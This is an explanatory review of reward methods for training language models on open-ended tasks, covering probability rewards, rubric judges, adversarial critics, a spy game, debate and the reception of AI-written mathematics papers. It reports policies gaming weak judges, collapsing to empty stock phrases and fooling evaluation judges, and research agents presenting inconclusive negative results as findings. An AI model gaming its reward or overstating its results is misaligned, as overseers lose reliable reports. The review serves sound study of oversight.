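VeriFree would reward the vague reasoning five times as much as the precise reasoning, because the precise reasoning leads to a correct answer in unexpected words.

Zhou and colleagues kept only questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens, which limits the variety of wordings. Their training raised Qwen3-8B from 59.8 to 67.2 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, while training with a verifier model raised it to 65.9. For two smaller models, the two methods produced scores within half a point of each other. The test questions are multiple choice, so these results are weak evidence of how either method handles differently worded answers. In a separate experiment on mathematics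 problems, they found that accepting several equivalent answers helped slightly.

*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens instead of multiplying them. In the example, "heart" is unlikely after the precise reasoning, but "attack" is nearly certain after "heart". The precise reasoning still wrongly scores lower than the vague reasoning, 0.52 against 0.60, but the gap almost disappears. RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference answer would get without any reasoning, and sets negative results to zero. The averaging matters most. When Yu and colleagues multiplied the probabilities instead, the trained model's score on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, fell from 55.4 to 33.5 percent.

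To see how well the reward tracks merit, they had people mark eight responses to each of 50 general questions as right or wrong. They then calculated the ROC-AUC, the chance that a right response scores higher than a wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 on average for random scores and 1 when every right response scores higher than every wrong one.

| Reward | ROC-AUC on general questions |
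|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0.61 |
| Trained verifier model | 0.69 |
| RLPR | About 0.90 |

For a pass/fail checker, the ROC-AUC equals (1 + J) / 2, where J is the Youden index, so 0.61 corresponds to a J of only 0.22. The rules again failed mainly by rejecting correct answers, though they reached an ROC-AUC of 0.95 on mathematics. So a reward that depends on the policy's own expectations can be a much better guide to merit than a rigid rule with no learned component.

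Training results also favor RLPR. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 40.5 percent on four general benchmarks before training, 44.4 percent after training with rules and 48.5 percent after RLPR. With Qwen2.5-7B, RLPR's advantage over rules was only 1.4 points. Fifty questions is a small sample, though, and one ROC-AUC for all correct answers doesn't show how those with unexpected wording scored. Gupta and Joshi's survey notes that probability rewards still give correct paraphrases too little credit.

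Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, extend the idea to long answers such as proofs. They want to maximise the log-probability of the reference answer, averaged over all the reasoning the policy might write. It is hard to estimate the gradient of that quantity from samples, so they use a lower bound that follows from Jensen's inequality:

log E[ π(y\* | x, z) ] ≥ E[ log π(y\* | x, z) ]

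The right-hand side is an ordinary average in which the reward for each piece of reasoning is the logarithm of the reference answer's probability. Their method, JEPO, also trains the policy to write the reference answer after whatever reasoning it produced. Zhou and colleagues object that this can teach the policy to give answers that contradict its reasoning. For example, if the reasoning ends with 7 apples and the reference answer is 6, the policy still learns to write 6. VeriFree reduces the problem by giving this part of the update less weight when the reference answer is improbable.

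Tang and colleagues report that JEPO does as well as RLVR on mathematics with short answers. It did better than plain imitation on proofs, but they measured how probable the trained model made the reference proofs, which doesn't measure validity. If the reference were a corrected induction proof about n² + n, a policy that reasoned to the handshake proof would make the reference text less likely and lose reward. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares several such rewards and finds that only the log-probability versions work for both short and long answers. With long answers, however, the policy's reasoning stayed very short, and training was little more than imitation of the references.

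### Comparing an answer with a reference text

Developers can also give a language model the reference answer, as Su and colleagues did, and have it judge whether the policy's answer matches. Such a generative verifier can match "myocardial infarction" to "heart attack". The reference answer determines what is correct, so the verifier's prior affects the verdict only through how it compares the two answers.

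Language models used as judges can accept answers that have no content. Gupta and Joshi describe tests in which the answer was only a punctuation mark or a stock phrase that usually opens a solution. Llama-3-70B accepted 81 percent of these on average, GPT-4o 15 percent and o1 6 percent. In one training run against a judge with this weakness, 94 percent of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". The survey also cites a comparison in which training with judges of at most 81 percent accuracy made the policy worse, while training with judges of at least 92 percent accuracy improved it.

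Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, avoid having a judge during training. Before training starts, a language model reads a good reference text, lists the key points and picks out keywords for each one. During training, a program finds those keywords in the policy's output and measures the longest sequence of them that appears in the same order as in the reference. For each key point, the score is

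length of the shared sequence / length of the longer keyword list

and the content reward is the average over all key points. The language model also writes small Python functions that check features such as length and formatting, and a weighted sum of their results gives a style reward. The final reward, called RLVRR, is the average of the two.

The reward uses no learned model during training, but it can still depend heavily on resemblance to the reference. Suppose the reference is an induction proof and the keywords for its main point are "induction", "k + 1" and "even", each appearing once. The faulty induction proof can contain all three in order and score 1. The handshake proof contains only "even" and scores 1/3. Jiang and colleagues use three references for each prompt and count the best match, but this helps an unusual answer only if one of the references is unusual in the same way.

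Users who give everyday instructions often want conventional content, and the method did well on these tasks. The table shows average scores on five instruction-following benchmarks for base models trained on 10,000 prompts, unless another number of prompts is listed.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the references | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Imitation, 100,000 prompts | 30.5 | 38.5 |
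| RLPR | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Rubric with GPT-4o-mini as judge | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 |

Language models grade several of these benchmarks, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the references, so part of the gain may come from a style that language models score highly. But RLVRR also beat the other rewards on IFEval, where programs check whether an output follows its instructions. With the 7B model, it scored 47.8, against 43.9 for the rubric.

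### Rubrics and critics

A rubric replaces the reference text with a list of criteria. Plesner and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which each prompt has its own criteria, each criterion has a positive or negative weight, and a judge answers yes or no to each. For a question about chest pain, the rubric might give 5 points for telling the reader to call an ambulance, give 3 for listing other warning signs, and subtract 6 for advising them to wait until morning. The reward is the total divided by the 8 points available. An answer that only recommends the ambulance gets 0.63, and one that lists the signs but advises waiting gets −0.38.

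A judge's taste affects its verdict less when it answers narrow questions than when it rates the whole answer. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a judge with a checklist was less accurate on a standard test than specialised reward models, but training with it produced better policies.

The judge still makes mistakes, mainly by accepting too much. On medical rubrics, one weak judge passed 10.3 percent of the criteria that a panel of leading models considered unmet and rejected 6.8 percent of those the panel considered met. On science rubrics, the figures were 19.8 and 4.4 percent. Policies quickly learn to exploit such weaknesses. When researchers planted eight biases in judges, policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps. Judges that reasoned before answering were harder to exploit. However, the policies trained on them also learned to fool the stronger judge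 used for evaluation, and won 89.6 percent of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

A long rubric takes a lot of work to apply, and its author can't list everything that might go wrong. Reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic (RLAC) has a second language model read each output and name the one criterion that the output is most likely to fail. A separate validator then checks only that criterion. The policy earns a reward if the output passes, and the critic earns one if it doesn't, so training pushes the critic to keep looking for new faults as the policy improves.

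If the validator can run a program on an input that the critic proposes, the critic's prior can't cause a false rejection, but it still affects which faults the critic looks for. If the critic finds a flaw in 60 percent of flawed answers, the other 40 percent pass, and they are probably the ones whose flaws look most plausible to a language model. For a short story, the validator would usually have to be another judge.

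### Turning the task into one that can be checked

Some developers turn an open-ended task into one with a right answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Auditable-Choice Reframing Unlocks RL-Based Verification for Open-Ended Tasks* using preference datasets, which pair a chosen answer with a rejected one for each prompt. They show the policy both answers in random order and ask which is better. A program gives a reward of 1 if the policy picks the chosen answer and 0 otherwise.

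The check is exact, but its answer key is an earlier preference judgment, so the reward inherits any bias toward familiar text. The policy is also trained to judge answers rather than write them, so its writing improves only if that training carries over.

A 14-billion-parameter model's average over eight benchmarks rose from 32.7 to 38.7 after training. But half of the training prompts were ordinary ones scored by a reward model, and training on such prompts alone raised the average to 36.3. The conversion apparently helped, but it can account for at most about 2.4 of the 6 points. More than half of that 2.4 comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark graded by a language model.

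Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, turn writing tasks into a spy game. Five copies of the policy get the same assignment, such as summarising a report, but one copy, the spy, gets the text with 20 percent masked. All five write their summaries, read one another's and vote on who the spy is. The game program assigned the role, so it can check every vote.

That exact check determines the voters' reward. The writers' reward depends on how many votes they receive from other copies of the policy, so it reflects those copies' opinions. Suppose the spy gets three votes, one of the other four players gets two and the rest get none. With both of the scoring rule's constants set to 1, the spy gets −2.5, the player with two votes gets −0.875 and the other three get 1.125 each, for a total of zero. The player with two votes loses reward whether its summary was poor or just different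 from the others.

Because the spy's identity is known, the voters earn nothing for agreeing on the wrong player. They learn to detect missing information, which matters more when judging a summary of a report than when judging a story. A story writer who takes the prompt in an unexpected direction may look like one who never saw all of it.

The results don't suggest that the game made stories more conventional. Ten doctoral students ranked anonymous stories for 400 prompts, half of them from a collection called WritingPrompts. On that half, they ranked the trained 4-billion-parameter model's story above the original model's 80 percent of the time. They preferred the trained model as often for novelty (80 percent), slightly more often for emotion (82.5 percent) and less often for consistency (64.5 percent). In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, the game did slightly worse than training on a rubric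 scored by GPT-4o, with 48 to 49 percent of wins, though GPT-4o may favour a model trained on its own verdicts. The rubric training cost about $900 in judging fees, which the game avoids.

A good conversion must exercise the abilities the original task needs. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on the summarising version of the game, its stories beat the original model's in 59 percent of GPT-4o's comparisons. After training on the mathematics version, the model's stories won only 41 percent.

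### Judge error and criterion error

A rubric can fail because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the criterion doesn't measure merit. Suppose someone with the textbook argument in mind writes a rubric for proofs that n² + n is even, with one point each for checking n = 0, assuming the claim for k, and writing out the expression for k + 1. Under this rubric, the faulty induction proof would get all three points and the valid handshake proof none.

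A judge that is right about each criterion 80 percent of the time gives the faulty proof an average score of 0.8 and the handshake proof 0.2. A perfect judge gives them 1 and 0. Removing the judge's errors widens the gap in favour of the faulty proof from 0.6 to 1, so training would push the policy harder toward it. A better judge would help if the criterion were instead that every step follows from the previous ones.

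An experiment on medical rubrics in Gupta and Joshi's survey separates the judge's errors from the rubric's omissions. The researchers looked at criteria that an answer hadn't met before training but that the judge credited later. With a weak judge, the share of these credits that were wrong grew from 39 to 65 percent during training, while with a strong judge there was no such growth. Yet when other judges compared whole answers without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent of prompts. Those judges were also models and may have had biases, but a majority that large suggests that the policy had learned to satisfy the rubric while getting worse on qualities the rubric left out.

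Writing better criteria requires better information about the task. A policy trained with rubrics that a model wrote without seeing reference answers scored 32.0 on HealthBench, a test of health advice, compared with 35.9 for rubrics written with reference answers. To measure judge error, a developer can have experts apply the same criteria and count how often the judge disagrees with them. To measure criterion error, the developer needs experts to rate whole answers without the rubric, and then compares their ratings with the scores that the rubric would give if applied correctly. Plesner and colleagues' comparison of cheap judges with expensive ones addresses only judge error, and only in part, since the expensive judges can be wrong too.

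The same distinction applies to methods without a rubric. RLVRR's keyword program hardly ever misapplies its rule, so nearly all of its errors are criterion errors. VeriFree calculates the reference answer's probability exactly, but that probability can be low even when the reasoning is good.

The table ranks the methods, from strongest to weakest, by how strongly their verdicts depend on something outside the model. A method's rank can change with the task, and a higher rank doesn't guarantee better training results.

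| Method | Anchor outside the model | Where the training prior enters |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial critic with a program as validator | The result of running the check | The choice of faults to look for |
| Generative verifier | A reference answer known to be correct | The judgment that two answers match |
| Reference probability (VeriFree, RLPR, JEPO) | A reference answer known to be correct | The policy's expectations about wording |
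| Keywords and style checks (RLVRR) | Reference texts, which a model may have written | The references and the choice of keywords |
| Rubric with a judge | The criteria, if people who know the subject wrote them | The judge's verdicts, and the criteria if a model wrote them |
| Multiple choice | An earlier preference between two answers | Any familiarity bias in that preference |
| Spy game | Which player received the incomplete text | The votes that determine the writers' rewards |
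| Majority vote | None | The policy's most common answer |
| Confidence | None | The whole verdict |

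## Merits that no automatic check measures

The reason a task has no checker determines whether it could have a much stronger oracle than it has now or will always depend on somebody's judgement.

Sometimes nobody can state precisely what success is. Mathematicians can often tell a proof that explains why a theorem is true from one that only shows that it is true, but nobody has defined explanation in a way that a program could apply. A developer might partly measure it by showing a proof to students and testing whether they can then prove a related theorem. But a policy could learn to raise the students' marks by hinting at the test question instead of explaining the proof.

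In other cases, success is easy to define but expensive or slow to observe. A drug that people start taking at 50 works if fewer of them have dementia at 80, but the trial would last 30 years. Better tools could make the most difference in these cases. A blood test that predicted dementia early would shorten the wait, though researchers would still need a few long trials to find out how well it predicted.

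Merit can also consist partly in people's judgement. A joke is funny if people find it funny, and there is no further fact for an instrument to detect. If an audience laughs more at familiar jokes, a reward that favours familiar jokes correctly reflects that audience's taste. But the reward can still be misleading if it averages different tastes. Suppose half of the audience gives joke A 10 out of 10 and joke B 1, the other half does the reverse, and everybody gives joke C 6. Joke C has the highest average, 6 against 5.5, even though each person gave another joke 10. Tools that track individual taste could avoid this loss, but they would still need people's reactions.

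Finally, merit can depend on what a field needs next. The value of a new definition in mathematics depends on what other mathematicians do with it, and can change while the definition stays the same. Better tools help least with this kind of merit, because no program can look up how widely mathematicians will use a definition. A model could forecast it, but a developer could only score the forecast years later.

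### True, important and well explained

Mathematics has the strongest checkers of any field, but even they don't measure most of these merits. Lean's kernel is independent of familiarity partly because it checks only whether a proof is valid. A policy rewarded for each new theorem could therefore keep collecting reward by proving 1 + 1 = 2, then 2 + 1 = 3, and so on. The kernel also doesn't measure how much a proof explains. Once somebody corrects the slip in the induction proof about n² + n, it gets the same reward as the handshake proof, although many readers would learn more from the handshake proof.

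On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields Medallists objected to the way AI companies use open problems as a benchmark. Their declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. It was a good proxy for a long time because people could seldom solve a famous problem without new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. When a model can produce solutions faster than anyone can absorb them, a solution is no longer a sign that people understand more.

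Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed that the field faces a crisis but didn't sign the declaration. Gowers (2026) explains in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* that some mathematicians seek understanding in order to solve problems, and others do the reverse. He thinks the field has done well with both, and he counts himself among those whose temperament is apparently wrong by the declaration's standards. A developer who wrote a rubric for good mathematics would have to take a side in this argument, and a more accurate judge wouldn't settle it.

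Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, defends machine proofs in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He points out that the classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb, and that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't digested. Kevin Buzzard similarly mentions, in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, papers with 20 authors who each understand only one part. The comparison is only partly fair, because each part of those papers has an author who understands it, while a machine proof can have parts that no person has ever understood.

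M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, wrote the other response in Proofs and Prompts. He agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but notes that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish. He finds it strange to build such a system and then blame machines for doing well in it.

### The reception of 722 manuscripts

OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts on 6 October, a few weeks after these arguments appeared. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, arranged in 372 groups. An average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

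Some objections were about whether the results were true. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after finding a sign error in one that also affected the other two, and revised 14 more. Those 17 are only 2.4 percent of the release, but the count covers only faults already found, and more than half of the papers came without any Lean code.

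Other objections would apply even if every proof were correct. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior academic who looked up the solution to one of his favourite problems and found the paper unintelligible. He said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* adds that other people had already proved some of the results, which would not stop a proof checker's kernel from accepting them.

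The Association for Human Mathematics rejected the whole exercise, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" in a statement covered by The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. It called the release a demonstration of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It also complained that OpenAI had ignored the main advice of the mathematicians it consulted, which was that companies shouldn't test advanced problems on their internal models at all. The advisers feared a two-tier system in which the companies' own researchers get ahead of everyone else. The association's reported 752 members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, so its view may not represent mathematicians in general.

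The release also hurt people. e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the 25 medallists, wept when he found that it settled 16 problems he had worked on for years. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said it had wiped out the research programmes of some mathematicians early in their careers. Buckmaster also accuses OpenAI of using his ideas about the Navier–Stokes equations, which OpenAI denies. Still, the loss he describes is easy to believe, because mathematicians also train by working on open problems. Gowers recalls that he learned a lot from failing to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11.

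However, OpenAI said it wanted to enable further progress, and some mathematicians were impressed. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function is never zero where the real part of its input is greater than 7/8, which is part of what the Riemann Hypothesis says. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote of it, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal".

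Mathematicians had wanted a result like that for more than a century, so the complaint that nobody asked for the work is weak there. It is stronger for the hundreds of lesser results that somebody now has to read. The Riemann manuscript's theorem became less important within six weeks, when Alpöge and Claude's proof of the full hypothesis made it a special case. Any value the manuscript keeps is in its method, which readers can judge only if they can follow the paper.

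### Is choosing the bottleneck?

OpenAI's model wrote the proofs, but people decided which problems to give it and which results to publish. Many people who use language models for research believe this selection is now the bottleneck. A model can write a thousand proposals for very little money, but if five are good, most of the remaining work is finding them.

A simple model of selection supports them. Suppose that the merit of ideas and a judge's ratings both follow bell curves, with a correlation of ρ. If the judge picks the highest-rated of n ideas, its expected merit, in standard deviations above the average idea, is

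ρ · m(n)

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve. This is about 2.5 for 100 ideas and 3.2 for 1,000. At the correlation of 0.16 that Si and colleagues found for human research ideas, the best-looking of 100 ideas is only 0.4 standard deviations better than average, and the best-looking of 1,000 is 0.5. A judge with a correlation of 0.5 would do much better with just 100 ideas, at 1.25. A judge with a correlation near zero, as for the model's ideas in that study, gains nothing from more ideas.

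In both OpenAI's work and FunSearch, people contributed the problem, and with it a reason to think that the answer would matter. A stronger version of the view, that the people who choose are the real discoverers, doesn't fit either case. It relies on the idea that even a program that types random letters would eventually produce a great theorem, and that the credit would belong to whoever recognised it. But typing one particular proof of 100 letters at random would take more than 10¹⁴¹ attempts on average. OpenAI published roughly one group of results for every 11 problems it posed, and a choice among 11 things is far too little selection to find a proof in random text. In FunSearch, the evaluator selected the programs without any human choice among them.

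The opposing view is that people can break most open-ended work into parts with measurable goals, even if the work looks uncheckable as a whole. If so, a program can make most of the choices.

### One model on two kinds of research

Two studies from the summer of 2026 are relevant to this disagreement. Both relied mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, which did well when it had a number to improve but badly when it had to decide for itself what would answer the question.

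Nobody has a checker for alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to behave as people intend. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, split off ten failures that already had benchmarks, such as deception and sycophancy. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed ways to train a small model, ran each one for about half an hour on a single GPU and sent the result to a separate evaluator. On each of three to five benchmarks, the evaluator computed

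(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

or how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean. A method that closed 60 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would have an ordinary average of 40 percent, but its geometric mean is zero. The agents therefore couldn't succeed by overfitting to one benchmark.

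For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and submitted ideas for seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents found a method better than the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers had only one attempt, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 scored methods. If 150 methods were equally good, measurement noise alone would put the highest score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average.

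In a more telling comparison, 30 runs started from a human idea and 30 others chose their own. The two groups did about equally well, so human judgement about where to look had no measurable benefit. This is hard to reconcile with the view that success depends mainly on human selection.

But people had already made the most important choices by deciding which failures mattered and which benchmarks represented them. When the agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others. Chen and colleagues also point out that a new or rare failure has no benchmark, so agents like these have nothing to work on.

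The agents' proposals also reflected their training prior. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods were versions of one approach that dominates the literature. The researchers then ran two more agents that could only try methods a model judge considered novel. The judge's novelty score for the winning method rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. Requiring novelty moved the agents away from familiar methods, but only tests could show whether the new methods were better. In separate behavioural audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

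In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two research papers that weren't yet public, with six days and $3,000 for model use for each. The researchers who wrote each original paper then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but they tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and presented inconclusive negative results as findings.

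Better selection wouldn't have rescued either project, since a perfect judge would also have rejected both papers. The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never got an acceptance. These reviews raised many of the faults that human experts later found, though a reviewer that rejects everything may not be able to tell good papers from bad ones. The agents responded by adding caveats. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, never changed course after that, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

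Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach, but this preference probably doesn't explain the rejections, because the agents had proposed directions similar to theirs, and originality was the highest score, or tied for it, on both papers. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which may do better.

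Breaking work into checkable parts therefore succeeded after people had identified the parts. To identify them, someone has to decide what evidence would settle a question and notice when a plan has failed. The agents in the open-ended study were bad at both.

### Strengthening the judge through debate

If no program can check an answer, a developer can try to help a person judge it better. In *AI Safety via Debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a debate in which two copies of a model argue for different answers, a person decides which one argued better, and training rewards the winner. They hoped it would be harder to lie in such a debate than to refute a lie.

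Suppose one debater defends an argument of a million steps, too long for the judge to read. The opponent asks what the argument has established by the halfway point, then says which half contains the mistake. After 20 such rounds, only one step is left, and the judge can check it. In the faulty induction proof, that step would be the false equation.

In theory, a judge who can do only a polynomial amount of work can settle any problem in NP with the help of one untrusted adviser, because the adviser can supply a certificate. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger than NP.

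Because real debaters don't play perfectly, a dishonest one can offer a long argument with a flaw that neither side can find. The honest one then knows that the conclusion is false but can't say which part to examine. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) address this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* by having the second debater give a probability for each part of the argument instead of locating the flaw. They prove that an honest debater can then win without much more computing power than the opponent, provided that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities.

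Experiments with debate have been encouraging when the debaters know something that the judge doesn't. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time after a debate and 60 percent without one. Weaker models acting as judges scored 76 and 48 percent. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on more kinds of task in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Debate consistently beat a single adviser who argued for an answer assigned at random. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

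All of those questions had right answers. Two debaters who disagree about whether a theorem is important can narrow their dispute to what other mathematicians will do with it, but then the judge has to guess. Debate could still improve the guess. Si and colleagues' reviewers noticed missing comparisons and high costs only after the experiments, and an opponent in a debate could have raised both beforehand.

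### Do experts favour the familiar?

Debate and peer review both end with a person's verdict, and people also take shortcuts. Terence Tao told Live Science that a terrible mathematician used to be a terrible writer too, which gave readers a warning, but that "AI has broken that signal". Readers who relied on that signal were judging a proof partly by how much it resembled good proofs, as a learned judge does.

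*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment on how experts judge novelty. The researchers ran a real grant competition at a research university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, producing 2,130 evaluations. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, perhaps because specialists see more flaws in work they know well. Expertise in a subject and a preference for conventional ideas can therefore separately affect the same score.

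The lower scores for novel proposals don't prove that the evaluators failed the typicality condition, because nobody knows how well the rejected projects would have turned out. If unusual projects fail more often, the lower scores were partly justified.

Experts are also inconsistent. NeurIPS, a large AI conference, twice had two committees review the same papers. In Kirgis and colleagues' summary of the results, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Both figures fit an acceptance rate of about 25 percent. Two committees accepting papers at random at that rate would disagree on 37.5 percent of them, so the reviewers did better than chance, though not by a wide margin. Adding reviewers would average out this noise, but it wouldn't remove a dislike of novelty that they all shared.

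A developer might try to correct for such a dislike with an automatic measure of novelty. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, tested several such measures on examples that people had sorted into creative and uncreative. One of them, the Creativity Index, measures how much of a text consists of phrases that don't appear on the web. Each pair in the table gives the creative group's score first, and a good measure would score that group higher.

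| Examples | Creativity Index | Perplexity | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories by people / by models | 0.72 / 0.53 | 7.03 / 7.36 | 2.69 / 2.02 |
| Unconventional / conventional solutions to practical problems | 0.76 / 0.75 | 13.98 / 14.11 | 3.02 / 2.60 |
| Accepted / rejected research papers | 0.71 / 0.71 | 8.62 / 8.50 | 2.84 / 2.85 |

Perplexity hardly separates the groups, with differences of less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and two of the three differences are in the wrong direction. A new idea can be expressed in ordinary words, so a bonus for high perplexity would mostly reward odd phrasing. The model judge did better on stories and practical problems, but when it judged the same example three times, its verdicts were consistent in only 40 percent of cases.

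None of the measures in the table distinguished accepted papers from rejected ones, but the labels may be part of the reason. Lu and colleagues matched the papers on soundness and presentation and treated acceptance as the sign of creativity. If reviewers mark down highly novel work, some of the most creative papers are in the rejected group.

A funding agency could measure the bias directly by funding a random sample of the novel proposals its reviewers reject. If those projects succeeded as often as conventional ones that were narrowly rejected, the reviewers had been penalising novelty itself. The results would take years, and someone would still have to decide what counted as success.
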